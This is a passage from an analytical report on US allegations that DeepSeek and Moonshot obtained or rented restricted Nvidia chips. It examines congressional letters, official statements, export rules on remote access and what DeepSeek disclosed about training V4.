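The committee's later statements were less cautious than its report. Its press release of the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to develop its model and might have acquired them in breach of the controls. SemiAnalysis's estimate covered all of the company's chips, not only those used for one model.

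Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), omitted the report's qualifications. It describes the report as revealing that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and outside vendors, although the report does not mention shell companies. The newsletter also lists the A100 among the restricted chips that raised concerns about enforcement, but DeepSeek's known A100 cluster is older than the restriction.

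In July 2025 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, that the April report had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled the development of R1 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). About H20s, the report contains only SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many DeepSeek had and a recommendation to restrict the chip. Two months after the letter, DeepSeek reported training R1 on H800s. It may well have used H20s to run R1 for its customers, which would also have been lawful.

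The July letter cites a separate US rule that the argument about DeepSeek usually leaves out. Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence to send even an otherwise unrestricted chip to China if the exporter knows the chip will go into a supercomputer. Moolenaar put the threshold at 200 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), or roughly 4,550 H20s. That works out to 44 trillion operations a second per chip, the H20's speed on 32-bit numbers. He alleged that Tencent had probably crossed the threshold.

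An H800 performs about 67 trillion such operations a second, so the same test can be applied to DeepSeek:

2,048 × 67 trillion ≈ 137 petaflops

The cluster DeepSeek described for V3 was therefore below the threshold, which was equivalent to about 3,000 H800s. The 10,000 H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would have been far above it if they were all in one place. A seller who knew of a plan to build such a cluster would have needed a licence even in the summer of 2023, when Nvidia could otherwise sell the H800 freely. DeepSeek's engineers said they stopped at just over two thousand chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This rule may be one of those constraints, though they did not name it. Moolenaar did not accuse DeepSeek of breaking the rule.

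### What the committee demanded from Nvidia

On the day of the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Jensen Huang at Nvidia. The law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) gives the deadline as 30 April and lists three demands:

- **Customers.** Nvidia was to list buyers of certain AI chips in China and other Asian countries. The request covered Hopper and Blackwell chips and went back to 1 January 2020, according to Shanthi M (2025), in *Nvidia Faces House Panel Probe Over Alleged Supply To China's DeepSeek*. It concerned 11 countries and customers that had bought more than 499 chips, according to Claims Journal (2025).
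- **Communications.** Nvidia was to hand over its correspondence with DeepSeek.
- **Contracts.** Nvidia was to provide its agreements with any Chinese entity that the US government had prohibited or restricted.

The customer list would probably not have included a careful smuggler who bought from server makers. In the Singapore case, for example, Nvidia's list might contain only Dell, Super Micro and Asus. A buyer could also have stayed under the threshold by splitting an order of 2,000 chips among five companies.

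DeepSeek was not on any restricted list, so the request for contracts could not have covered it, leaving only the request for correspondence. Nvidia produced documents, and the committee made some of their contents public nine months after the deadline.

### Nvidia's records and the letter of January 2026

Moolenaar described the records in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026. The US government had just set formal terms for selling the H200 to China, requiring exporters to certify that no military user will get the chips. Moolenaar wanted strict enforcement, even if it stopped the sales altogether, and used DeepSeek as his example of a civilian customer whose work had reached the Chinese military.

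According to the letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency. Nvidia also proposed to offer DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a ready-made package that lets businesses run a model on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia materials describe using R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to promote the "ecosystem flywheel" of AI and to improve its own products.

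This is ordinary behaviour for a chip company, which benefits when well-known models run well on its hardware. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He wrote that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" when the two companies worked together, that nothing in the public record showed that it was a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it accordingly.

US blacklists restrict dealings with particular companies, and DeepSeek was not on one in 2024. Nvidia could therefore legally help DeepSeek's engineers as it would help any other customer. Sending DeepSeek an H100 that year still required a licence, because the rules on advanced chips apply to China as a whole.

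### Independent support or an echo?

A committee unfriendly to DeepSeek obtained internal records from Nvidia, which made the chips. According to the letter, the records put V3's training at 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s. This figure would be the best outside evidence for DeepSeek's account if Nvidia had measured or checked it.

But Nvidia's staff had probably just copied it from DeepSeek's technical report, which contains the same words. The report also contains the other phrase that Moolenaar quoted to show how Nvidia had helped, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which DeepSeek used to describe its own engineering. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) repeated Moolenaar's interpretation that the co-design was partly Nvidia's. Nvidia's engineers may have contributed a great deal, but a phrase from DeepSeek's paper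 is not evidence that they did.

Moolenaar gave no date for the sentence. DeepSeek published the technical report in the last week of December 2024. If an Nvidia employee wrote the sentence before Christmas, DeepSeek must have shared its results early, which would suggest that the two companies worked closely together. According to Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*, the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024. But some of the material Moolenaar quoted must be later, because it refers to the open-source R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

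Even with an early date, the number would not be independent evidence, because Nvidia would still have got it from DeepSeek. Independent evidence could include performance logs from the training run or support requests that identify individual chips, which engineers often see when they help a customer speed up its software. Moolenaar quoted no such evidence, and the committee has not published the documents.

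The records give some support to the more modest claim that DeepSeek had H800s. Moolenaar called the chips "deprecated", in quotation marks, apparently quoting Nvidia, so Nvidia's staff seem to have thought of DeepSeek as a user of that older chip. They could have noticed if the software they were helping with had been running on a different chip. The claim also fits the design of V3, which DeepSeek had adapted to the H800's slow links.

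Moolenaar's omissions may be more informative. He had argued since April 2025 that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips, and an Nvidia email mentioning H100s in Hangzhou would have been his strongest evidence. He cited only his committee's earlier report for that claim, so the records he had seen presumably contained nothing better. This counts slightly in DeepSeek's favour, but a company with smuggled H100s would hardly have told Nvidia about them. Nvidia's staff also had good reason not to ask, because US rules forbid anyone to service a chip they know was exported illegally.

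The letter does not settle whether DeepSeek acquired the H800s legally. Moolenaar called them "export-controlled", which was true in 2024, when Nvidia was helping DeepSeek. He did not say when DeepSeek had bought them, how many it had or who sold them. If Nvidia sold them directly, its sales records should contain this information.

Moolenaar's argument is also in tension with the committee's earlier one. In April 2025 the committee had stressed DeepSeek's huge stock of chips. Moolenaar now accepted DeepSeek's low figure for V3, because it suggested that Nvidia's help had let a Chinese company get around a shortage. The two arguments are compatible, but a hidden stock of H100s becomes less necessary to explain V3 as efficiency explains more of it.

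Nvidia's statement, as reported by Nellis, addressed the military argument and did not dispute the quotations. Nvidia said that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, which contacted it outside Chinese business hours, and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment.

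### No public finding

None of the inquiries that began in 2025 appears to have led to a public finding on DeepSeek's chips by the end of January 2026. The FBI and the Commerce Department had neither announced charges or penalties against the company nor cleared it. A State Department official made new allegations to Reuters in June 2025 but published no evidence.

Moolenaar wrote to the head of the department that had reportedly been investigating DeepSeek for a year, to show that the company could not be trusted with American chips. He did not mention the investigation. This suggests that the department had released no findings, because a finding would have been obvious evidence for him to cite.

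The Commerce Department's silence is hard to interpret, because export investigations can take years and officials need not announce that they have dropped one. The department may have found nothing, or it may have found H100s without being able to prove who sent them. Lutnick had told the Senate that DeepSeek "found their ways around" the controls, but after he had led the department for most of 2025, it had still not published any evidence of this.

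## From June 2025: the allegation of shell companies and chips used abroad

While the Commerce Department kept quiet about its inquiry, a senior State Department official spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025. The official said DeepSeek had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls" on American chips, and was also trying to use such chips remotely in data centres there. A shell company exists on paper but does little or no business of its own. Remote use did not normally break US law at the time.

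### What DeepSeek sought and what it had

The table separates attempts from accomplished facts in the official's account, as NDTV and the Taipei Times carried it.

| Subject | What the official said DeepSeek had done | Was it lawful in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies in Southeast Asia | "Sought to use" them | Not if they bought restricted chips for DeepSeek without a licence |
| Data centres in Southeast Asia | "Is seeking to access" them | Generally yes |
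| H100s | Has access to "large volumes" | Depends on where the chips were and who owned them |
| China's military and intelligence services | Has helped them and will probably continue | Not a breach of the chip rules in itself, but it could restrict what suppliers may do for DeepSeek |

The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and did not give details of the shell companies or explain how DeepSeek had got access to the H100s. As with SemiAnalysis's estimate, "access" could mean chips in Hangzhou or chips rented in Malaysia.

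An attempt to get into data centres that was still under way in June 2025 cannot explain how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, which it had released five or six months earlier. It could have helped with V4, which came out the following April.

Some coverage dropped these distinctions. NDTV reported in its headline that DeepSeek had "evaded" export controls, which the official had declined to confirm. An AI-generated summary above the article changed "sought to use" into a statement that DeepSeek uses shell companies to get restricted chips.

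The official cited no purchase or rental contract and gave no number of chips. The only figure offered as evidence was more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify those records, and they concern who used DeepSeek's services, not which chips DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips or the shell companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. Nvidia said it does not support parties that have violated US export controls, and that the controls had in effect shut it out of China's data centre market. Nvidia's claim that DeepSeek had used H800s and not H100s would have been hard to establish for rented chips, because Nvidia's sales records would at best show who owned them.

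The week before, Malaysia's trade ministry had said it was investigating whether a Chinese company in the country was training language models on servers with Nvidia chips. The ministry did not name the company, so its inquiry does not support the claim about DeepSeek. The State Department official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time" when asked about sanctions or further export controls against DeepSeek.

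### How renting hides the user

When a company rents GPUs, the owner keeps the servers in its own building, supplies power and cooling, and gives the customer's engineers accounts to log in and run programs. The customer usually pays by the GPU hour or reserves a whole cluster for months.

In the simplest case, the owner of the chips signs a contract with the company whose engineers log in, and knows who is using them. But suppose a Malaysian firm owns 2,000 H100s and leases them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller signs a contract with a new Thai company owned by an AI developer in Hangzhou, and the developer's engineers log in with the Thai company's accounts.

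The server maker knows its Malaysian customer, the Malaysian firm knows the reseller, and the reseller's contract names a Thai company. Each can truthfully name the customer it dealt with, and may never have heard of the developer in Hangzhou.

Technical records may not show who used the chips or which model they ran. The owner can see that the chips are in heavy use, but a customer who controls the software can keep the model private. A Chinese internet address would suggest a user in China, but Chinese engineers can connect through a server in Singapore or fly to Malaysia and work there.

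They can also carry the data with them. At about four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3 take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The finished model is about 700 gigabytes and would take less than two hours to send home over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

Resellers and subsidiaries also have ordinary purposes. A reseller may lease a whole cluster and divide it among customers too small to lease one themselves, and a foreign subsidiary may handle local taxes and contracts. Using a middleman is therefore not evidence of concealment, but an investigator has to get records from every company in the chain, often in several countries.

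Such a chain can include companies with no obvious connection to AI chips, as in a deal involving Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, for a rental agreement from August 2026. According to the documents, Moonshot was to rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, owned the servers. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

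The documents do not show how the drinks company got the servers. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, said they did no business with the firms involved. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

These servers were in Qingyang, in western China, so this was not remote use of chips abroad. Renting a chip inside China does not make an unlawful export lawful, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence. The price was about 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was willing to pay far more for chips in China even though it could still lawfully rent them abroad. It may have wanted to keep its data in China or failed to find enough capacity elsewhere.

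### What the guidance of May 2025 changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. On 13 May, about five weeks before the Reuters interview, it warned suppliers of a limit to this position in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). A supplier may need a licence if it knows both that the chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

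The warning covered exporters who sell chips to a data centre, data centres that switch their chips to such work, and Americans who support it. Training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company did not meet the second condition, so the statement did not ban all chip rentals to DeepSeek.

The State Department official's claims about the military could have changed that. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS warned suppliers not to avoid a licence by deliberately ignoring the facts. After June 2025, a supplier who knew that DeepSeek was the customer would have had more reason to ask what the model was for. But "military intelligence" is narrower than the armed forces, so work for an army research institute would not necessarily count. US officials had not alleged that Nvidia knew of any work DeepSeek did for the military.

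BIS also wrote that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. A Malaysian data centre that depended on Nvidia for its next generation of chips would have taken that threat seriously.

BIS also published a list of warning signs for chip sellers. One was a cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. In the example above, the reseller might give that assurance in good faith, because its customer was a Thai company.

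The guidance also recommended closer scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would power nearly 8,000 H100s. A cluster the size of the one DeepSeek described for V3, with 2,048 chips in 256 servers, needs about 2.6 megawatts. A data centre built for one such cluster would have fallen below the threshold.

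### Buying through a subsidiary

Renting chips from a foreign owner is legally different from owning them through a foreign subsidiary. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. They would therefore have needed one to send H100s to a shell company buying for DeepSeek, even if the servers stayed in Malaysia.

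Suppliers may not all have read the rules that way. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), US officials examined whether firms had used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and a memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. The confusion may have come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing but had not yet withdrawn. Morrison Foerster noted that this made it unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. The parts in doubt included some that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

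The memo did not stop Chinese companies from renting Blackwell chips. Congress was considering a bill that would let BIS stop such rentals.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority to regulate the remote use of AI chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted.

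Senators had introduced their own version in late 2025. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, which is close to what the State Department official had said about DeepSeek. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence if it found that the access endangered national security.

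Supporters of the bill disagreed about its scope. The think tank IAPS argued in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls do "not clearly reach" rented computing power, but that the Senate text defined cloud services too narrowly.

The Remote Access Security Act was still moving through Congress on 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). That month senators were preparing to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), but the Act was not one of them.

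### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It regulates remote access less directly, through the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies rather than the act of logging in. The duty to get a licence falls on the exporter, or on the data centre's owner or operator if it takes on such customers later, and not on the Chinese customer.

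To account for middlemen, the rule covers indirect as well as direct access and applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. In the earlier example, the data centre's operator would have to trace the customer through the Singapore reseller and the Thai company to the developer in Hangzhou. It might still not find the developer, because the shell's owners could lie.

The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of total TPP. An H800 scores about 15,800, so DeepSeek's reported clusters compare with the limit as follows:

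V3: 2,048 × 15,800 ≈ 32.4 million

R1: 512 × 15,800 ≈ 8.1 million

A supplier would now need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster like the one for V3, but would not need one for a cluster like R1's if DeepSeek were the site's only Chinese customer. The limit applies to computing power at any one time, not the total used, so a cluster just below it could supply all of V3's 2.8 million GPU hours in about five months. Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting a larger cluster between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, as Morrison Foerster explain.

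Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Training a general language model like V4 would not be exempt.

### The accusation against Moonshot

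In July 2026 the White House made a more specific accusation against Moonshot than the State Department had made against DeepSeek. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", referring to a Blackwell product. ChinaTechNews reported that Kratsios thought Moonshot had probably used the chips to train its models. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model the week before his post.

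Kratsios spoke on the record, named the chip and the country, and described both acts as having happened. The State Department official had spoken anonymously about H100s and "Southeast Asia", and said only that DeepSeek was seeking to use data centres there. Thai officials could check Kratsios's claim by looking for data centres with GB300s and asking who had rented them. To check the claim about DeepSeek in the same way, someone would first have to learn which country and which company the official meant. The later allegation that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips named a chip generation, but it concerned hardware inside China.

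Kratsios's accusation is easier to test because it names a country, but that detail does not prove it. His post also accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios had presented no evidence that K3 incorporated those answers. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the accusations. The documents about the servers in Qingyang do not confirm the claim about K3's training either, because they concern a deal signed in August, after K3 came out.

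*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) described Kratsios's accusation as covering both the purchase of Blackwell systems and the rental of time on foreign clouds. These also have different legal consequences. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, whoever supplied them needed a licence, even outside China. If it only rented GB300s from a Thai or American owner, the export rules in July 2026 did not generally forbid it.

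### Which remote use was lawful, and when

The same distinction applies to DeepSeek. The table covers chips above the export limits, such as the H100 and Blackwell.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek rents chips abroad from a non-Chinese owner, up to 12 million TPP | Generally lawful without a licence | Generally lawful without a licence |
| DeepSeek rents more than that | Generally lawful without a licence | The supplier needs a licence, with 90 days' grace for existing services |
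| The supplier knows the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Could need a licence, as BIS spelled out in May 2025 | Could need a licence at any size |
| DeepSeek's subsidiary buys chips and keeps them abroad | The supplier has needed a licence since late 2023 | The supplier needs a licence |
| DeepSeek rents smuggled chips inside China | Unlawful if DeepSeek knew of the smuggling | Unlawful if DeepSeek knew of the smuggling |

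BIS may not agree that every earlier deal was "generally lawful", given what it claimed about past rentals in its November rule. No court has tested those claims in a decision on DeepSeek.

DeepSeek released all three disputed models before the November rule. If it trained any of them on chips rented from a foreign owner, the rental would probably have been lawful, even for Blackwell chips, unless the supplier knew of a forbidden military use. A November 2026 analysis reported a trace of Blackwell in V4's weights, but that trace could have come from a lawful rental.

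An alleged shell company that only signed a lease with a Malaysian data centre would generally have complied with US export law, although it might have committed fraud under local law if it lied about its customer. If a shell bought the servers for DeepSeek, its supplier would have needed a licence. The State Department official said DeepSeek wanted the shells "to evade export controls", which suggests they were meant to buy chips, but did not say that any of them had done so.

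## December 2025 to April 2026: the allegation that DeepSeek V4 used smuggled Blackwell chips

On 10 December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips that smugglers had brought into China, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. DeepSeek released V4 that April without saying which chips it had used.

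### The scheme The Information described

*The Information* had reported on sham data centres before, but this time it connected them with DeepSeek. The steps below follow its account as summarised by DigiTimes (2025) and by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*:

1. Shell companies in Southeast Asia bought enough Nvidia servers to fill a data centre and installed them there.
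2. Contractors for the server makers inspected the site and approved it.
3. Smugglers took the servers apart and carried the pieces into China, some of them in suitcases.
4. Someone put the servers back together in China for DeepSeek.

The smugglers also gave customs officers false information, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

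The scheme exploits the timing of the inspection. An inspector who found a non-Chinese company running Blackwells in Malaysia in 2025, for example, would generally have had nothing to object to, and the inspection would not show where the servers were a month later.

The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that weighs more than a tonne. Even an eight-chip Blackwell server weighs about 140 kilograms, so the couriers must have carried them in parts. If DeepSeek had 3,000 chips, for example, someone had to dismantle and move 375 servers. Couriers could have taken that many across the border over several months.

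The sham data centres could also have been small enough to avoid extra checks. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 375 of them need a little over 5 megawatts. That is about half the level at which the US guidance of May 2025 advised suppliers to check more carefully.

The claim had six sources, more than most claims about DeepSeek's chips, but it isn't clear how much each of them knew. Someone who had seen the servers in China would be a much better witness than a dealer who had only heard where they were going. The remark about which servers smugglers prefer suggests that some of the six knew the smuggling trade in general. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) noted that the countries were unspecified, so none of their governments had an obvious reason to open an inquiry.

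The number of chips changed as other outlets repeated the story. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put it at 2,000 to 2,300, the low end of "several thousand", and identified the chips as B100s and B200s.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners, and had received no tips about them. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

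Nvidia was commenting on the alleged smuggling method and did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells, although in June it had specifically denied that DeepSeek used H100s. It may have been unable to rule Blackwells out, because if a scheme was designed to fool the server makers' inspectors, Nvidia's records would show an ordinary sale in Southeast Asia.

PhoneArena pointed out that the US Justice Department had recently broken up an operation that smuggled more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s into China. At $27,000 each, that is about 6,000 chips. The case makes smuggling on the alleged scale more plausible, but it involved an older generation of chips and is not evidence about DeepSeek.

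### The official's statement of February 2026

Ten weeks later, on 23 February, the senior official told Reuters on condition of anonymity that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official stated this without qualification, but said only that the chips were "likely" in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

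The official would not say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The official stressed that US policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". Reuters wrote that DeepSeek's use of the chips "could" violate the export controls. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, did not respond.

If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone almost certainly broke US law, because Nvidia had never been free to sell Blackwells to China. Whether DeepSeek did would depend on what it knew about the export. But the official was less sure of the chips' location than of their type. If the official was right about the type but wrong about the location, DeepSeek might have rented Blackwells abroad, which was generally lawful at the time.

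Reuters reported the word "likely" near the top of its story, but the last paragraph said the US government had confirmed that the chips were used at the Inner Mongolia facility. That is a strong description of an anonymous statement that came with no evidence. Two former White House officials quoted in the story, Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, treated the claim as established and used it in the debate over selling H200s to China. McGuire argued that companies already violating the controls would not respect conditions on new sales. Khan said that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short they were of domestic chips.

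It is also hard to tell whether the official's statement is independent of *The Information*'s six sources. US intelligence may have located the cluster by its own means, but officials had also had ten weeks to read the article, and one of them could have been among its sources. The official did go further than the article in saying that DeepSeek had used Blackwells to train the model. *The Information* had written that DeepSeek was "developing" a model with them, which could mean running experiments on them.

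The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of its use of American chips. This makes the allegation harder to disprove, because if an examination of the model found no sign of Blackwells, DeepSeek might have removed the signs or never used the chips. A November 2026 analysis of V4's weights did report a sign of Blackwells. The official's other prediction was that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips, according to a second Reuters story, which The Standard carried as *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

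That story reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to prepare their software for V4, but had not shown the model to Nvidia or its American rival AMD. AI developers normally share major models with the leading chipmakers before release, and Nvidia's engineers had worked closely with DeepSeek in 2024. A company with smuggled Blackwells would have good reason to keep those engineers away. DeepSeek might equally have been helping domestic suppliers, as Beijing wanted. Reuters could not determine the reason, but Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy.

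### Did DeepSeek deny it?

PhoneArena wrote in December that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. If real, the denial would be DeepSeek's only public answer to the allegation. But PhoneArena did not name a spokesperson, quote a statement or link to a document, and there is no good source for the denial.

Better-sourced reports say that DeepSeek did not comment on the allegation. DigiTimes wrote that the company did not respond to requests for comment on the December story, and OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek Uses Banned Nvidia Chips for AI Model* reported no immediate response. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters in February either. On the day of V4's release, Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reported that the company had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not commented on whether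 they were subject to export bans. Reuters probably would not have written this if DeepSeek had publicly denied using Blackwells four months earlier.

The supposed denial may be a garbled version of older news. DeepSeek had said it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and reports in August 2025 said it had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware, those reports said the attempt had failed and DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

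DeepSeek's release notes for V4 are another reason to disregard the denial. DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to rely only on its official accounts and warned, "Statements from other channels do not reflect our views." The company has not replied to the allegation, but it rarely answers questions about its chips, so its silence is not an admission.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026, in two versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the design and training method at length, but its training sections omit the hardware information that DeepSeek gave for V3.

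| | V3 technical report | Training sections of the V4 technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Training chip | H800 | Not given |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not given |
| GPU hours | 2.788 million | Not given |
| Training cost | $5.576 million | Not given |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens for Pro, 32 trillion for Flash |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion for Pro, 13 billion for Flash |

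The English release notes do not mention chips. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) has an entry for required hardware, but it covers the machines needed to run the finished model. Reuters reported at the release, in a story carried by The Standard, that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used for training.

DeepSeek had reasons to say less about V4, whatever chips it used. Its openness about V3 had led to more than a year of accusations, and if it had used Huawei chips, it might not want to draw Washington's attention to its supplier. But the omission prevents outsiders from repeating for V4 the check they made on V3's GPU hours.

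They can still estimate the computation. The rule of thumb used for V3 (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

Together they come to about 3.7 times as much compute as V3. The 2,048 H800s that pre-trained V3 in 54 days would need about 200 days at the same speed. DeepSeek could finish in about 60 days with 3,000 B200s, also running at 35% of their peak.

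So DeepSeek did not need Blackwells to train V4. Its known cluster could have done the pre-training in less than seven of the 16 months between the two releases. But that estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and post-training, for which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and combined their abilities in the final one. DeepSeek was also improving its older models during those months, so relying on the known cluster alone would have been inconvenient. A company in this position would badly want several thousand newer chips. That gives DeepSeek a plausible motive but does not otherwise support the allegation.

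### Traces of the hardware in the technical report

Some of the engineering described in *DeepSeek-V4* suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips of some kind. To make training exactly repeatable, DeepSeek's engineers rewrote one step so that each streaming multiprocessor in an Nvidia GPU stores its partial results separately. They would have had little reason to write this code if DeepSeek had trained V4 only on Huawei's chips. They also describe scheduling work on "our GPU cluster".

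It is much harder to tell which generation the Nvidia chips were. The V4 report has a calculation similar to the one in the V3 report that pointed to H800s, but it uses variables for the link speeds instead of actual figures. By this calculation, a chip needs one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to avoid waiting for data.

The bandwidth requirement does not show that DeepSeek had moved on from the H800, because chips run far below their peak speed during training. At the average speed Zhao and colleagues reported for V3, 385 trillion operations a second, an H800 would need about 63 gigabytes a second, and its NVLink carries 200 in each direction. At its 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion operations a second, it would need about 320 gigabytes a second, which is more than its NVLink can carry but within the 450 of an H100.

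DeepSeek also dropped V3's rule that the experts handling a token could be spread across no more than four servers. A faster network might explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Each token in V4 uses only six of the specialised experts instead of eight, and the engineers had found better ways to move data while the chips were calculating.

The number format is a more interesting hint. DeepSeek stores most of V4's expert weights in a 4-bit floating-point format (a binary form of scientific notation), and one part of the model multiplies numbers in this format directly. Blackwell was the first Nvidia generation that could calculate in such a format, and Hopper chips cannot. However, the report says that DeepSeek's training software converted the expert weights to 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can handle, before calculating with them. Huawei's new Ascend 950 also supports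 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so DeepSeek may have chosen the format for the chips on which V4 would later run.

### How much of V4 Huawei's chips trained

Much of the coverage in April described V4 as a model for Huawei chips, and customers can run it on them. But a company can train a model on one manufacturer's chips and then adapt the software to run it on another's, without training the model again.

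Most of what Huawei announced was about running V4. Its engineers said the whole range of Ascend "SuperNode" systems was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference (running a finished model), according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper added that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training. SemiAnalysis also described Huawei's release-day support as support for inference. He Hui, director of semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, told Reuters that V4 showed top Chinese models could now "run on Chinese hardware".

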